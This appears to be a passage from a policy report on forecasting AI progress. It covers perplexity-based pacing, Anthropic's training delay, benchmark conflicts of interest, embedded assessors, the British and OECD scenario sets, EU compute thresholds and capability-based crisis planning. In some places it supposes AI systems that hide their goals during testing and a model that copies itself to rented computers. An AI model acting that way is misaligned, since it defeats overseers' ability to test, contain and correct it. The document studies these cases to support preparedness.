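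Pachocki had already conceded the point about reinforcement learning. He also conceded that companies use different test data, that perplexity does not correspond to any task people care about, and that nobody knows the lowest possible loss. The difference in test data is especially awkward because OpenAI's published figures come from its own internal codebase, so no outsider can reproduce them.

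Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* examines how much a limit would slow progress, using models whose trained weights are public. At a constant perplexity, their capability scores still rose 52% as fast as the open-weight frontier (95% interval 35% to 75%). If the same held for the leading companies, a limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that the pattern would hold so neatly, since companies facing a limit would put more effort into everything else.

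Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support the idea as one of several measures but show that a company could easily cheat. A very capable model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on any text containing that letter, because it would give the right token a probability of zero. An auditor would notice such a crude trick but might miss a subtler one. Research would also continue under the limit, so a company that broke the agreement could catch up quickly. They also note that Pachocki did not say who would decide whether a company had complied.

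It is unclear how far the companies' interests explain the dispute. TheZvi observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 but then fell quickly. A limit on loss would therefore restrict the part of OpenAI's work that is now improving fastest, which is some evidence of good faith. But a limit set at the level of OpenAI's best unreleased model would also stop rivals from overtaking the company. Kaplan prefers a combination of measures that includes capability indexes, direct tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and outside auditors inside companies. This combination is better than any single number, but Anthropic's capability index is also its own version. Larsen and colleagues think an outside organisation could fairly easily make a shared dataset to test every company's models. That would be a better start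 than asking each company to trust another's measure.

### Anthropic's training delay

Anthropic also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to a paragraph by Amodei reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Amodei says the company wanted to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights, and that no incident prompted the decision. He calls the delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

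The AI Futures Project modelled the six-week delay and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, less than a tenth of its length. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, explains that Anthropic's research would continue during the delay, but thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. Amodei could still be right about the cost, since six weeks may matter a lot to a company's market position even if it barely changes when someone builds a dangerous system.

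Waiting periods would have more effect. During one, a company may not use a new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day period as an experiment, and Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days. The table gives Lifland's median estimates of the resulting delays.

| Waiting period | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work |
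|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These estimates assume that companies apply the rule throughout the period of rapid progress. The longer estimate also assumes that they apply it to every small improvement from January 2027. The group that produced the estimates wants a much longer, international slowdown, so it would help to compare them with estimates from people who don't.

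Outsiders cannot verify the delay itself because, as Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see when training begins. But the post cites one good piece of evidence for the delay. Anthropic had already said in its October prospectus for investors that it was delaying a new base model for more than a month, and had listed the slower progress among the risks to its business. A company can face legal penalties for false statements in a prospectus, so the delay was probably real. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% on the morning of Amodei's essay, but index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is poor evidence that investors liked the delay.

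### When developers influence the test

A forecast of a benchmark score is a good test only if the forecaster can't influence the benchmark. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions. Sarma and colleagues report that contributing mathematicians did not learn this until the day in December 2024 when OpenAI announced its o3 model's score.

Epoch AI, the research group that built the benchmark, admitted that it should have been more open. It said that its agreement with OpenAI had prevented earlier disclosure and that OpenAI had promised verbally not to train on the problems. Nat McAleese, an OpenAI researcher, said the company had downloaded the problems only long after fixing o3's training data. That may well be true, but outsiders could not check it. OpenAI had announced a score of about 25%, but Epoch AI measured about 10% when it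 tested the version released in April 2025. The two tests may have used different problems and amounts of computing power, and OpenAI said it had adjusted the released model for speed and everyday use. An outsider who correctly forecast the released model's score could have seemed far too pessimistic after the December announcement.

In Meta's case, the model tested was not the one released. A specially tuned version of Llama 4 Maverick came second on LM Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes between anonymous answers. The released version later came 32nd. Meta replied that it experiments with many custom versions, and denied training on test sets. The leaderboard's operators said Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the model, and changed their rules. Meta had labelled the model as experimental, so the fault was partly in rules that let a company enter a model nobody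 else could use.

There are other cases like these. Sarma and colleagues cite research that found outside tests often produce substantially lower scores than developers report, partly because developers prompt their models in nonstandard ways.

### Outsiders inside the companies

Giving outsiders access to a developer can reduce its advantage in knowledge. METR's staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, with the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time, and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis.

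Their findings were more cautious than staff impressions and more alarming than most outsiders had expected. They also showed that the main estimate was uncertain, since different choices in the analysis gave a speed-up of between 1.1 and 2.9 times. When METR included models from every developer, the speed-up was 1.4 times. Either Anthropic's earlier scores had been too low, or its models were less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

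The terms let Anthropic redact anything that was not public, but METR could disclose the redactions and say which conclusions depended on the missing material. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions mean that the public has to trust METR instead of Anthropic. The exchange is still worthwhile, since METR publicly questioned the company's position on its warning threshold.

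Both companies have since made such access more permanent. In October Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with an agreed scope. These assessors publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. TheZvi thinks both companies have given less access than they promised, largely to protect their intellectual property.

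The comparison with bank examiners is too generous, because they work for a regulator that can demand documents and impose penalties, while METR is there by invitation. A company may not renew its agreement with an assessor who criticises it too often. Permanent access would still help with simple factual questions. For example, an assessor who had seen Anthropic's training schedule in October could have confirmed the six-week delay in one sentence.

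### Forecasts lodged in advance

Assessors could also hold a company's private forecasts. Anthropic already makes such forecasts. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews' German republication of METR's summary, lists forecasts of future models' results among the data METR saw. If a company gave an assessor such forecasts every quarter, with dates and probabilities, the assessor could later publish how accurate they were without revealing secret methods.

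Sealed forecasts would help to separate what a company knows from what it has an interest in saying. Suppose a company tells investors that an automated researcher is 90% likely by a certain date but puts the probability at 60% in a sealed forecast. A standard way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the probability and the result, counting a failure as 0 and a success as 1. If the project fails, the public forecast scores 0.81 and the sealed one 0.36, where lower is better. The company knew more than it told investors, and the difference between the scores measures how much it exaggerated. A forecast also cannot attract investors or alarm rivals while it stays sealed, but the company can still work to make it come true, so the forecast should state the budget, computing power and release plans it assumes.

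A company without an assessor could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its forecast, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the document. But it could publish fingerprints of ten contradictory forecasts and later reveal only the most accurate one. To prevent this, an independent register would need to list every forecast and open all of them on a fixed date.

Disclosing interests would take less work and could begin at once. Sarma and colleagues recommend clearer disclosure of funding and institutional ties, which would have prevented much of the trouble over FrontierMath. Developers could likewise state with each forecast whether they are raising money or asking for a change in the law, and whether the forecaster owns their shares. The assessors should also disclose free services and past employment. Readers would then know which way to expect the error, though disclosure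 would not make a biased forecast accurate. They could check that expectation against the lodged forecasts once enough of the forecast dates had passed.

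## How regulators use forecasts and scenarios of AI

A developer can rewrite its safety framework in weeks, but a government may need years to pass a law or build a testing laboratory. Governments therefore have to make rules for models that nobody has built yet. The British government uses scenarios to prepare, and the European Union has written forecasts into its rules.

### Five British scenarios for 2030

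The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five futures that officials can use to test their policies. The office, which advises British ministers, wrote it with the science department and the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. They chose six critical uncertainties and scored each scenario from 1 to 5 on each one.

| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
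|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

Access measures how many companies and countries can build and use leading models. A high security score means that AI stays under control and malicious users do less harm. The scores are rough, and the office gives Slow Burn a 3 for access in one place and a 2 in another.

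In Slow Burn, shortages of computing power and specialised data slow progress after 2028, and most organisations limit what AI may do. In Open Frontier, AI is equally capable, but models that anyone can download nearly match the best ones, and attackers generally stay ahead of defenders. In both Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, AI can do most of what a remote worker does. In Augmented Growth, people stay involved in most tasks and unemployment remains stable. In Transformation Economy, two American companies hold nearly the whole market, employers replace staff, and unemployment reaches recession levels. In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029, and the leading system hides goals of its own.

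The two pairs are the most useful part of the set because capability is the same within each pair, so officials can see how much depends on who owns the models and how employers use them.

The office did not estimate how likely each scenario is, because it thinks more data or calculation cannot resolve this kind of uncertainty. But its key findings include forecasts. For example, it expects a few companies to keep dominating the most advanced AI, whereas in its Open Frontier scenario many companies and countries compete at the frontier. A reader can infer that the office considers this scenario less likely than the others, but not how much less likely.

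The five scenarios leave out new British policies so that departments can add their own and see what changes. This is sensible for testing policies. The office also warns that AI could cause serious harm without government intervention, but scenarios without new policies provide no evidence of how much harm intervention would prevent. Readers could also mistake these baselines for predictions, as journalists have done with the International Energy Agency's Current Policies Scenario.

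### From 32 combinations to five

The UK Government Office for Science wrote its first set of AI scenarios in 2023 for that November's AI Safety Summit, and the government published it in April 2025. *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) explains the method. Researchers listed 27 uncertainties and sorted them into five groups: capability, access, safety, use and geopolitics. They gave each group two extreme outcomes, which made 32 (2⁵) combinations.

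They then used morphological analysis to discard combinations that seemed implausible or incoherent, which left 13. Experts voted on these to help choose five that were diverse and interesting enough to be useful. More than 70 experts contributed to the project as a whole.

The experts chose scenarios for variety, so the number of each type does not indicate its probability. Three of the five had a capability score of 4 or 5, but this does not mean that the experts gave highly capable AI a 60% chance. The decision to discard 19 combinations also reflects what seemed plausible in 2023, before several years in which AI progress surprised most forecasters.

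For the 2026 edition, the office separated labour displacement from adoption, since a company can use AI widely without cutting jobs. A sixth uncertainty with two outcomes would have doubled the combinations to 64, but the office revised its existing scenarios instead of starting again. It made three main changes to the set:

- "AI Disappoints" became Slow Burn, because the office no longer thought that AI was likely to disappoint conclusively.
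- "Unpredictable Advanced AI" and "Advanced AI on a Knife Edge" merged into Take-Off.
- Augmented Growth filled the free place. The first edition had deliberately left out any largely favourable future.

The meaning of low capability also changed between 2023 and 2026, from systems that only responded to requests under human oversight to systems that could automate many digital tasks but struggled with long, open-ended ones.

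The office had also commissioned workshops with 32 members of the public, who preferred AI Disappoints to the other scenarios because it frightened them less. That scenario has probably proved the least accurate of the five so far.

### The OECD's four scenarios

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, published its own scenarios in February 2026. In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) describe futures in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates, and compare each with an earlier technology. They liken stalled progress to the speed of passenger aircraft, which levelled off around 1960, and continued progress to Moore's law.

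They also extended trends in AI's time horizon on several kinds of task. The table shows their rule for each scenario and some results for mid-2030.

| Scenario | Rule | Software | Using websites | Driving without help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalls | Levels off at twice the late-2025 length | 4 hours | 4 minutes | 3 hours |
| Slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 2 days | 1 hour | 10 hours |
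| Continues | Doubling time stays the same | 24 days | 14 days | 1 day |
| Accelerates | Each doubling is 10% faster than the last | Over 1 month | Over 1 month | 1 day |

These figures make the OECD's scenarios much easier to check than the British ones. They also show that a word such as "continues" can describe very different changes. Under the same rule, AI goes from tasks that take minutes to tasks that take weeks on websites, but only from hours to a day in driving.

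A "day" here seems to mean 24 hours of work, not a working day. The starting point for software was about two hours, half the figure for stalled progress. Doubling every seven months from October 2025 to mid-2030, or eight times, raises it to about 512 hours. That is close to 24 days of 24 hours, but it is 64 working days of eight hours. An official who read "24 days" as roughly a month of office work would underestimate the task by a factor of three.

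Hobbs and colleagues assigned no probabilities either, but they reported that the experts they consulted mostly expected something between slower and continued progress, while considering a much wider range plausible. This gives officials some idea of how likely different outcomes are without suggesting more precision than the experts had.

### The low-progress scenarios so far

The AI Disappoints scenario included two turning points for 2025: a brief financial crisis as investors abandoned AI, and widespread ridicule of AI companies for promising too much. Investment grew instead, with capital spending by the largest technology companies more than doubling between 2023 and 2025, according to the Government Office for Science. ChatGPT's weekly users rose from about 200 million in mid-2024 to about 800 million in late 2025.

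The OECD's scenario of stalled progress was out of date when it appeared. Its evidence ended in October 2025, and it put AI's time horizon on software tasks at four hours in 2030. Claude Opus 4.5 had already passed four hours by the end of 2025. METR's figure for November 2026 was 27 hours, on harder tasks. That is more than half of the 48 hours in the OECD's scenario of slower progress for 2030, with three and a half years left.

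A plateau could still come later. Hobbs and colleagues themselves suggest that AI could advance rapidly until 2027 and then stop. Events have ruled out only a plateau at the 2025 level, unless governments or companies withdraw existing models.

Slow Burn is harder to judge because its slowdown begins only after 2028. At the lowest capability score, it describes AI in 2030 as supporting scientific discoveries but unable to drive breakthroughs on its own. That already looks wrong, because in September 2026, three months after the office published the scenario, OpenAI announced an AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem. AI could still be weak at original work in other fields, where answers are harder to check.

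The low adoption described in Slow Burn has proved much more accurate. The Government Office for Science reports that only about one in four British firms used AI in 2026, and fewer than a third of the employees in those firms did. AI is therefore already better in some fields than the scenario describes, but adoption is not far from the scenario's level.

### Gaps in the scenario sets

None of the five British scenarios combines highly capable AI with low adoption. The three that score 3 or more for capability all score 4 or 5 for adoption. The office acknowledges that law, culture or a shortage of computing power could keep adoption low even if AI became very capable, and Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect something similar in their account of AI as a normal technology. The first edition included such a scenario, Unpredictable Advanced AI, which scored 5 for capability and 2 for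 adoption, but the office merged it into a scenario with high adoption.

Both sets also leave out very early rapid progress. Take-Off begins in 2029, and the OECD describes its fastest scenario as it would look in 2030. The AI Futures Project forecasts automated research in 2027, earlier than either. Officials can test policies against that forecast even if they do not believe it. For example, a policy that takes three years to introduce could succeed in Take-Off but come too late if the same events began in 2027.

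The middle British scenarios assume slower progress than METR's trend implies. The office describes them as a continuation of current trends, with AI completing tasks that take a person a month or longer by 2030. But it also reports that the time horizon rose from 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. That is 7.5 doublings in 23 months, or one every three months, although elsewhere the office gives the doubling time as seven months. Even at seven months, a 12-hour horizon would reach a working month of 167 hours in the spring of 2028. The scenarios cover far more kinds of work than METR's tasks do, which could justify the slower pace, but officials should not treat the middle scenarios as what happens if METR's trend simply continues.

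### The risk of a shared baseline

The office wants its scenarios to become a "shared baseline" for thinking about AI across government. There is a good case for this, because departments that use the same scenarios can at least find out when they disagree. If the finance ministry plans for stable employment while the welfare ministry plans for mass unemployment, at least one of their budgets will be wrong, and the error may go unnoticed until there is a shortfall.

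But a shared set of five scenarios can itself become an official future. Officials would debate which scenario was coming and stop noticing what all five had in common, such as the link between capability and adoption.

The Department of Health and Social Care narrowed the set further. It treated highly capable AI as a baseline assumption and used only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. It reasoned that the important question for health care is how the system uses advanced AI, not whether such AI will exist. Recent progress supports the assumption about capability. But the choice also removed the two scenarios with the lowest adoption, and hospitals may well adopt AI slowly. The department still treated the depth of adoption as uncertain and interviewed clinicians, regulators and academics, which may have restored some of that variety.

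Agreement between official bodies can give false reassurance too. The British and OECD sets of scenarios have similar trajectories, and in places their wording is almost identical. Both rely on METR's data. The British office thanks Hobbs among its outside experts, and the OECD interviewed a member of the AI Security Institute. Sharing expertise is reasonable, but it means the two sets are not independent evidence of which futures are plausible.

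One remedy would be to require each department to add a scenario that contradicts something all five have in common. Another would be to publish shared signposts. The office asks policy teams how they would know which future was approaching but lets them choose what to monitor, so departments could use the same scenarios and still disagree about which one was unfolding.

### Forecasts in EU rules

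The EU's AI Act of 2024 imposes extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to pose this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. The European Commission can change this threshold and designate models below it as posing systemic risk.

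The threshold contains a hidden forecast, that the most dangerous abilities will require at least this much computing. That becomes less likely as training methods improve. Hobbs and colleagues cite research showing that from 2012 to 2023 the computing needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. The 30 months from June 2024, when the EU adopted the Act, to December 2026 would allow 3.75 more halvings:

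10²⁵ / 2^3.75 ≈ 7 × 10²³

On that trend, a developer could now match a model that was at the threshold in 2024 with about a thirteenth of the computing, and the presumption would not apply to the new model. Meanwhile, the computing used for the largest models has been growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, a company whose biggest training run was a tenth of the threshold would reach it in about 20 months. A fixed threshold therefore covers a growing number of companies while missing a growing number of capable small models.

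The Act also requires a forecast from the company. Article 52 gives it two weeks to notify the Commission after it meets the threshold or learns that it will. This is one of the easier forecasts for a company to make about itself, because it reserves its chips before training starts. A company that plans to use 20,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, at 40% of capacity can expect to reach the threshold after about 14 and a half days.

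The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, calls for a much harder forecast. Signing it is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories define risk tiers for their models and describe the safeguards each tier would require. They must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and may draw on surveys or forecasts made with other companies. They must explain their assumptions and uncertainties.

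The Commission therefore depends on the companies it regulates to define the tiers, make the forecasts and run most of the tests, as they do under their own safety frameworks. A company that sets its next tier very high can honestly report that the tier is years away. Companies also define their tiers differently, so the Commission cannot easily compare their forecast dates.

The requirement could still become useful, because the Commission will receive dated forecasts that it can later score. A company that expected to reach a tier in 2029 but reached it in 2027 would have to explain the difference, and officials could allow for similar errors in its next forecast. The scores would be meaningful only if the Commission prevented companies from redefining a tier after forecasting when they would reach it.

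### What independent testers can supply

An independent tester can give every company's models the same tasks and check whether a model has crossed the threshold for a tier. It can also keep those tasks unchanged long enough to measure a trend. Companies have little reason to keep a test unchanged once their products don't stand out on it.

Testers can collect some evidence without any company's permission. According to the Government Office for Science, the AI Security Institute studied more than 1,000 public interfaces that let AI systems use outside tools. From December 2024 to July 2025, new finance interfaces increasingly let AI carry out transactions, such as transferring assets, instead of only reading data. This shows how much freedom people are giving AI, which a developer's forecast of its next model would not reveal.

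Outside tests reveal little about a company's plans, so a regulator that wants to know what will exist in two years also needs information about computing budgets, unfinished models and release dates. The assessors now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI see some of this information, but only by agreement with the companies. The European Commission has had stronger powers since August 2026. It can demand information from developers of general-purpose models, and it can evaluate the models itself or appoint independent experts to do so. These powers will help only if the Commission can hire people who know what information to request.

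### Planning for capabilities

Officials can also prepare without deciding which future is likely. Capability-based planning, which defence ministries already use, starts from what a government would need to be able to do in a crisis. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) applies it to AI. For example, suppose an unreleased model copies itself to rented computers. Officials can ask who would notice, which agency would take charge and whether it could legally order the computers' owner to shut the model down. They don't need to estimate the probability of this scenario to find out that no agency has that authority.

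The approach responds to a weakness in how governments rank risks. An influenza pandemic topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not allow for people without symptoms spreading Covid-19. Britain's security risk assessment also leaves out risks judged extremely unlikely and emerging risks more than two years away.

Mengesha and colleagues built a library of just under 30 scenarios in four groups: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. For each group they chose three questions with two possible answers each, such as whether someone intended the harm, and looked for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations of answers. They wanted to avoid the imbalance in a set of American planning scenarios from the 2000s, in which 12 of the 15 involved terrorism.

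They defined a capability as an action applied to a target, such as containing a model that is already in use, and listed 65. For each capability and scenario, a rater answers three yes-or-no questions:

1. Does the scenario create a need for this capability?
2. Could a competent government improvise it in time?
3. Would the response fail without it?

The rater then scores how effective the capability would be and how much damage using it would do, each on a three-point scale. Governments can apply different priorities to the same ratings. One might want capabilities that help in many scenarios and rarely cause severe damage, while another might count only those that could change the course of a crisis.

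The pilot covered 13 of the 65 capabilities, and nobody rated any of them more than twice. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most priorities. But mobilising institutions was decisive in only 4% of scenarios, while containing a model already in use was decisive in 32%. This makes sense, since coordination helps in almost any crisis but is seldom enough to end it.

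Governments would find it hardest to improvise a response to a loss of control over AI. The gap between the capabilities they would need and those they could improvise was 62% for loss of control and 57% for concentration of power, compared with 38% for biological threats and 36% for cyberattacks. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities at once.

The researchers acknowledge that these figures illustrate the method more than they measure preparedness. A complete set of ratings would take about 1,800 judgements from each rater. Giving every scenario the same weight doesn't avoid the problem of probabilities, because the results then depend heavily on which scenarios are chosen. When several scenarios fitted a combination, the researchers picked the more severe one, which probably makes drastic measures look useful more often. They also rated the damage from using a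 capability but not the cost of building it, which a finance ministry would ask about first.

The library also depends on fairly advanced AI. The researchers compared it with the five British scenarios and found that every crisis was possible in at least two of them, but only about 14% of the crises fitted the Slow Burn scenario. A government can use the method to decide what to build, but it needs a forecast to decide when to start.

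### One decision, three approaches

Suppose, as an invented example, that in January 2027 the British government considers a rule on AI agents. It would let an agent run payments, hospital systems or power networks without human approval only if a government laboratory had tested the underlying model. The laboratory would take 18 months to build, so it would open in July 2028.

The trend comes first because it shows how much time the government has. At the rate METR now measures, models would complete half of month-long test tasks by about September 2027, ten months before the laboratory opened. At the older, slower rate, they would do so in June 2028, a month before it opened. These are early estimates, since agents may need much longer to do such work reliably in a real power company. But neither date gives the government a reason to wait, and the earlier one suggests hiring outside testers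 until the laboratory opens.

The government then tries the rule in the five British scenarios.

| Scenario | What happens to the rule | Useful change |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Few organisations want unsupervised agents, so the laboratory has little to do | Start small, with an option to expand |
| Open Frontier | Users modify downloadable models faster than anyone can test them | License the organisation running the agent as well as testing the model |
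| Augmented Growth | The rule works well, and allies have similar standards | Accept allies' test results |
| Transformation Economy | Failing one of two dominant models could disrupt much of the economy | Require a way to operate without AI |
| Take-Off | The model hides its goals during the test | Limit what any agent can access, even if it passes |

A laboratory that tests models is enough only in the Augmented Growth scenario. Limits on access and a way to operate without AI would help in most of the others, so the government adds both to the rule. It also checks whether anyone could quickly disconnect an agent in an emergency, the kind of capability that Mengesha's team would rate.

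Next, a critical researcher identifies two assumptions behind both the five scenarios and the proposed rule: that organisations will want unsupervised agents in essential services, and that the state's task is to make them safe. The researcher asks who wants these agents. A hospital's managers may hope to save money, while its patients may want a doctor to approve any change to their treatment, however well the model performs. The government might conclude that some decisions will always need a person's approval, which it could not have learned from test results.

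The researcher also notices that capable AI spreads quickly in every scenario. If hospitals adopt it slowly, the rule could delay useful tools that carry little risk. The government therefore exempts agents that only schedule appointments or draft letters.

Finally, the government chooses signposts and decides in advance what each would trigger.

| Signpost | What the government does |
|---|---|
| A model reaches 80 hours on METR's current tasks before August 2027 | Plans for the faster trend and brings in outside testers |
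| Downloadable models match the best closed ones within a month | Moves money from testing models to inspecting the organisations that use them |
| A developer refuses to provide a model before release | Bars that model from essential services until the laboratory has tested it |
| By 2029, few hospitals have applied to use unsupervised agents | Reviews whether the rule or a lack of demand is responsible |

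The first signpost distinguishes between the two trends. Starting from 27 hours, a model would reach 80 hours in about May 2027 at the faster rate and about October 2027 at the slower one. This signpost works only if METR keeps using the same tasks, so the government should agree on a substitute measure before it needs one.

The government could have its auditors decide whether a signpost has been reached, with a fixed date for each review. The laboratory should not do this job. Its budget would depend on there being dangerous models to test, so it too would have an interest in the answer.
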